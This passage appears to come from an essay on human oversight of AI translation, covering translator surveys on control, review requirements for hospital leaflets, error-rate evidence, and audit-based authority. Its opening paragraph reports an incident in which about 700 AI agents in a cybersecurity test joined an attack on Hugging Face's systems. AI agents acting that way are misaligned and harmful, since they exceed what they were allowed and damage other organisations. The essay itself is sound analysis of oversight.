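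In July 2026, about 700 AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to METR, a non-profit that investigated the incident. The harm came from what the agents did to another organisation's computers, so checking what they wrote would not have been enough. Such cases strengthen the argument that people must control which systems an agent can reach and what it may do there, but add little to the argument that someone must read every translation.

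### Who translators expect to be in control

Human authority over a system can mean the authority of a translator or of the company that employs her. Jiménez-Crespo (2024), in *Exploring professional translators’ attitudes towards control and autonomy*, surveyed 41 translators in the United States in May 2024. They rated their control over the technology they used at an average of 76 out of 100. When he asked them to imagine working on a platform built around AI, the average fell to 47.

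He then asked who would be in control if they were not. In 73% of the answers, respondents named other people or companies, most often developers and large technology companies, followed by translation agencies and clients. They named algorithms or machines in only 6%.

Jiménez-Crespo (2025), in *Human-Centered AI and the Future of Translation Technologies*, also sorted 298 written answers by theme, from a slightly larger group of 50 translators. The answers show what control meant to them. Translators wanted to be able to switch a tool off or turn down a job that required it. Some objected to locked segments, passages they can't change in the software. They also wanted to write the first version themselves instead of always starting from a suggestion.

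A reviewer who meets a locked segment is in the loop but has no authority to change it. If the line about milk is locked because the hospital approved it last year, the reviewer may notice the missing "not" but be unable to restore it. More experienced translators expected to keep more control, perhaps because they can afford to refuse work.

The sample was small, and Jiménez-Crespo recruited partly through professional associations and social media, so people with strong opinions may have been more likely to reply. In 2024, none of the 41 respondents reported that a client or employer required them to use LLMs, so they were predicting conditions they had not yet experienced. Still, their answers make it reasonable to ask, of any plan to remove reviewers, whether the people who decide are also the people who save money.

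### A human for every high-stakes text

People who accept all this evidence can still disagree about how much autonomy to allow. The most cautious position is that a qualified person should approve every high-stakes text before anyone uses it. The best argument for this is that good average performance doesn't help a patient who is harmed by an individual error. The position also doesn't depend on anyone having measured the software correctly, which is a considerable advantage given how little is known about shared blind spots.

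The main difficulty is that review probably becomes less effective as better software makes errors rarer. Review also delays the reply to a patient who writes at two in the morning. If her language has few qualified translators, she may get no reply at all.

### A human until the measurements justify removal

A hospital could instead keep the reviewer until tests show that the software does as well without her. This bases the requirement on its purpose and allows different answers for Spanish and Kazakh. The tests would compare texts that the software has translated and checked with the same texts after human review. The reviewer in the earlier example, who caught half of the serious errors but introduced one into 0.5% of leaflets, adds more serious errors than she removes once fewer than 1% of leaflets contain one when they reach her.

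It is difficult to gather enough evidence of a system's reliability before that evidence goes out of date. By the rule of three, a hospital that checks 50 translated leaflets a week and finds no serious errors would need six weeks to show that the serious error rate is probably below 1%. To show a rate below 0.1%, it would need 3,000 leaflets without a serious error, which would take more than a year for one language. It would have to start again if the supplier replaced the model.

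Twenty hospitals that used the same version for similar leaflets could pool their results and reach 3,000 in three weeks. They would still need qualified reviewers to judge those leaflets, and someone without a financial interest in the answer to decide when the evidence was good enough.

### Human authority over rules, thresholds and audits

The position that allows the most autonomy leaves individual texts to machines. People decide what the software may translate, set minimum scores for releasing a text, audit samples and switch the software off when necessary. This is the only arrangement that could work for a trillion words a month. It also lets one human decision prevent thousands of errors, and it can meet the conditions for meaningful human control if the people in charge understand the system and accept responsibility for it.

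Reviewing a sample does not protect a patient whose leaflet is wrong but was not sampled. Score thresholds can catch such errors only if the scores are reliable, and the Russian texts that passed as Kazakh show that the scores may not be.

This form of authority also depends on keeping enough reviewers to do the audits and to take over if the software fails one. A hospital that has dismissed its Korean reviewers can still switch the software off, but would then have nobody to translate the leaflets.
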